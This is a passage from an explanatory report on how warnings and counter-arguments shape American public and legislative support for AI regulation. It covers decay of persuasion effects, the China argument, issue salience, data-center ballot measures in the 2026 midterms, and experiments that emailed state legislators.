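times as wide. Separate samples would need almost three times as many people to match it.

The centre is well placed to run such a test because it had already interviewed the same people twice before September. A third interview in the autumn would provide two measurements from before the warnings and one from after, enough for a rough estimate of the trend. The centre could also add a question about extinction, which its list of AI's effects left out, but it would have no answers from July for comparison.

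Researchers could also ask panel members whether they had heard about Coxon or Amodei, and compare how far each group moved. Suppose that concern rose from 40% to 50% among people who had heard and from 30% to 34% among those who had not. The extra movement is

(50 − 40) − (34 − 30) = 6 points.

Subtracting the second group's change removes anything that affected everyone equally, such as a general drift towards pessimism, but not the effect of the Hugging Face hack, because people who follow the news closely enough to know Coxon's name would also have read about the hack. Some people would also forget what they had heard, or claim to have heard of a resignation because they felt they ought to know about it.

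## How long the effects last and whether support becomes law

A bill can take months or years to become law, so a warning about AI helps the bill's supporters only if some of its effect lasts until legislators vote. Most survey experiments can't show whether an effect lasts that long, because participants answer minutes after reading. To measure how fast an effect fades, researchers have to question the same people again days or weeks later, without repeating the message, and compare them with a control group.

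### Effects after a week and after a month

Follow-up studies on other subjects have found that effects last for very different lengths of time. In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let political scientists randomize when its first television ads started in different parts of the state and how often they ran. Daily telephone polls showed a strong rise in Perry's support where the ads were running, but most of it had gone about a week later (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*).

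Newspaper opinion articles had much more lasting effects in *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018). The articles moved readers' views on their subjects by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the researchers could still detect an effect a month later. An article gives reasons that a reader can remember and repeat, while a 30-second advertisement has little room for them. Voters also tend to see the other candidate's advertisements soon afterwards.

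Climate news is closer to AI warnings in subject. In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage on climate beliefs and attitudes*, Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) tracked its effects by questioning Americans several times over a period of weeks. Articles about climate science at first made readers' beliefs more accurate and raised their support for government action, but these gains shrank with time, and reading sceptical opinion pieces could eliminate them.

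Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on AI headlines had no such follow-up.

To see why decay matters, suppose that a warning raises support for an AI law by 8 points and that the effect halves every week. After t weeks, what remains is

8 × (1/2)ᵗ points.

If people hear the warning again every week, and each repetition adds another 8 points, the effects accumulate.

| Weeks since the first warning | Heard once | Heard every week |
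|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 15.9 |

The weekly column cannot exceed 16 points, because at that level the warning's effect fades by 8 points each week and repeating the warning adds 8 back. The midterm elections were on 3 November 2026, a little over seven weeks after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. On these assumptions, an essay that nobody repeated would have had almost no effect left by then.

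The example understates how long the effects of some messages last. If the op-eds' effect had halved every week, only a sixteenth of it would have remained after four weeks, too little for the researchers to detect. The example also overstates the benefit of repetition, because the people who are easiest to persuade will mostly have changed their minds the first time. Repetition would help even less for rules that are already popular, because support for them has less room to grow.

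### When someone argues back

People who hear a warning about AI usually also hear someone dispute it. Political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) studied competing arguments in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, with one experiment on limits to urban growth and another on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They had a separate group rate the strength of various arguments, then gave participants different combinations. One strong argument for limiting urban growth was that it protects open space, and one strong argument against was that it makes housing more expensive.

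An argument's strength mattered more than how often people heard it. Two strong arguments on opposite sides left opinion near where it would have been without either. When a strong argument competed with a weak one, opinion moved toward the strong one. A weak argument could also push people away from its own side by making that side look short of reasons.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated competing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but those who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it.

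If a rebuttal lowered support by 8 points, it would cancel out the warning that raised support by 8 points, provided people heard both on the same day. If the rebuttal came three weeks after the warning, only 1 point of the warning's effect would remain, so support would end up 7 points lower than if people had heard neither. If the warning came three weeks after the rebuttal, support would end up 7 points higher. Opponents of a bill might therefore do best to make their argument in the week of the vote.

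### The argument that China would win

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often argue that rules would slow American companies while China carried on, so the United States would lose its lead and the world might be no safer. People make a similar argument in China, and hawks in each country can point to those in the other. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the computer scientist Wen Gao, who called AI a "strategic commanding height" for competition among major powers, and argues that this way of thinking makes international coordination harder.

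Many Americans accept at least part of the argument. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that most of the 2,000 people surveyed thought it important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that Americans are three times as likely to say China is ahead as to say their own country is, though many aren't sure. Someone who thinks China is already ahead might feel more urgency about catching up, or might see less of a lead to protect.

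The broader claim that rules hold back innovation also persuades people. In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland presented 1,202 adults with arguments against requiring some AI programs to pass a government test. Between 59% and 69% found them convincing. The program still concluded that the public is wary of government regulation but more wary of AI without constraints.

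When polls make people choose between AI safety and competitiveness, they tend to choose safety. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might let China take the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less supportive of regulation than Democrats, but more of them wanted it than opposed it. In another of the firm's surveys a year earlier, most voters wanted the United States to keep its lead but also preferred stricter rules at the cost of competitiveness.

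*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar ranking from a March 2026 poll. The Human Artistry Campaign, which represents artists whose work AI threatens, commissioned the poll.

These polls show that the China argument doesn't win over a majority, but not how many people it persuades. Everyone in the April survey had to weigh China against safety, so there was no control group. Suppose 80% of people would support stricter rules if nobody mentioned China, and 55% support them when someone does. A newspaper could truthfully report that voters reject the argument, even though it had reduced support by 25 points. If support would have been 57% without the argument, it made little difference. A pollster could tell these cases apart by mentioning China to a random half of the sample.

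A survey experiment from 2018 did assign messages about China at random, though it didn't measure support for regulation. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that some participants read an article saying that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead. Others read an article that quoted either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking and said an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China on safety. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%.

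Many participants saw no conflict between investing and cooperating. Across the sample, answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. The messages may have had little effect because they argued about a tradeoff that many participants didn't believe existed.

Supporters of regulation can answer the China argument by proposing rules that bind China too. In the focus groups in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Gallup found that 19% of Republicans wanted the country to develop AI independently, while larger shares preferred to work with allies. But an agreement with allies would not bind China, so this answer works only if people think China would sign and comply.

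### Why broad support can produce no law

Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. Yet Republican leaders in Congress twice tried to stop states from regulating AI. After both attempts failed, President Trump ordered officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework, according to Toscano and Stone.

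Politicians can oppose a law that most voters support and still keep their jobs, partly because of salience, which is how much an issue affects people's votes. A voter may support a law but choose candidates for other reasons. Suppose a legislator has 100,000 voters, of whom 75,000 favour an AI safety bill and 25,000 oppose it. Only 1% of the supporters would change their vote over the bill, compared with 4% of the opponents, some of whom work for AI companies. Backing it would win her 750 votes and lose her 1,000.

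Widespread public support does not always become law. In April 2013, for example, a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the US Senate, six short of the 60 it needed, although polls had found that about nine in ten Americans supported it.

Lobbying also makes it harder for public support to become law, since a company facing a costly audit will follow a bill through every committee, while most people who would support the bill will never hear of it. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about everyday harms will make AI more salient, but they did not measure salience in their message test.

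### How high AI ranked before the election

AI became more prominent in 2026 but remained far from the top of voters' priorities. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected polls for the newsletter *Transformer* a few days before the midterms. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) cites an October NBC News poll, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives a figure from NBC's exit poll.

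| Poll | What it asked | AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding your vote, in your own words | under 0.5% |
| The same, battleground states | The same | under 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country (data centers) | 3% |
| NBC exit poll, November | A crucial or major factor in your vote | 56% |

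Most of the gap between 3% and 56% probably comes from the difference between the questions, since a voter can name only one most important issue but several major factors. A voter who calls data centers a major factor might mean that they changed her vote or only that she dislikes them.

Even the low figures put AI above crime, gun policy and racism in the battleground poll and above education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Data centers were hardly a political issue in 2025, according to Reason.

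Hashim and colleagues point out that people who vote solely on gun safety or abortion can swing an election, even though neither has ever been among most voters' top five issues. The 3% of voters who prioritize AI could do the same in a close race, provided they would otherwise have split between the parties.

### What the midterms did and did not decide

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, says AI became a prominent issue for candidates of both parties, who campaigned mainly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Extinction came up much less often, though in one Montana advertisement the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause it.

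Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned about the economy (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*).

In other accounts, AI had more influence on the midterms. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers helped shape important races. PBS News notes in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control. But Democrats won almost everywhere that year, including in places where data centers were not an issue. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors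 data centers, reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, perhaps because Republicans had turned against data centers too.

Campaign groups' records are just as hard to interpret. Gage reports that political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million, and that two of them, both critical of the industry, opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Such groups tend to choose opponents they think they can beat, so some or all of the 11 might have lost anyway.

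Before the election, Toscano and Stone had tried to isolate the effect of a candidate's position on AI in an experiment. They randomly varied the candidate's party and position, and asked people whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Support for making AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. But each participant learned only one thing about the candidate, so they didn't have to weigh AI against the economy, as voters do in a real campaign. Toscano and Stone also advise caution about what people say they would do.

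Opinion became policy most directly where people voted on a measure instead of a candidate. Local ballots included 41 measures on data centers, most of them bans, pauses or zoning limits, and the industry lost 39 by Reason's count and 40 by Gage's. Because a ballot measure covers one subject, a voter who ranks that subject twentieth in importance counts as much as one who ranks it first. The results are weak evidence about fear of AI itself, since voters' main worry about data centers was the price of electricity.

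The election may also have made a national AI law more likely, even though few people based their vote on AI. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved. With the 56 Senate seats he thought possible, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and Trump would still have to sign the bill. If it becomes law, broad support for regulation will have mattered partly because voters unhappy about prices elected politicians who already wanted AI rules.

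### Lawmakers as an audience

Campaigners can also take their warnings directly to lawmakers, who are not experts on AI either. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Across both surveys, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed.

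ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and support for regulating AI rose sharply.

| Officials who thought AI should be regulated | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. As with the public, Democrats and Republicans differed more on policies than on what they expected AI to do. Over the same year, the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Two surveys a year apart can't show how much of this was due to warnings. Support may also have become more partisan since then. *How new issues become polarized*, a study that includes a survey of 129 state legislators, describes early AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and examines how partisanship takes hold.

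*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment from late 2021 that tested which kind of message gets lawmakers' attention. Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI. They randomly varied whether the email told a story, gave expert information or only introduced the think tank. The stories and expert information emphasised either economic and international competition or ethical and social effects. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

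Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the plain introduction, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the introduction, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story.

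Lawmakers engaged about equally with emails about competition and emails about ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that this held regardless of party. Legislatures with more staff and resources responded more, so emails like these may be least helpful to the legislatures that most need the information.

Lawmakers who pay attention to an issue may not vote for regulation, and the experiment did not measure their views on regulation afterwards. Expert information can affect their policy views. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* reports that legislators often had inaccurate and biased beliefs about what proposals would cost, but that expert research made those beliefs more accurate and more closely related to their positions. Legislators were much like the public in this respect.

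Stories are a riskier way to persuade legislators. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could lower state legislators' support for early childcare policies. A story about a wrongful arrest might therefore get a legislator to open an email about facial recognition but make her less willing to vote for a bill to regulate it.
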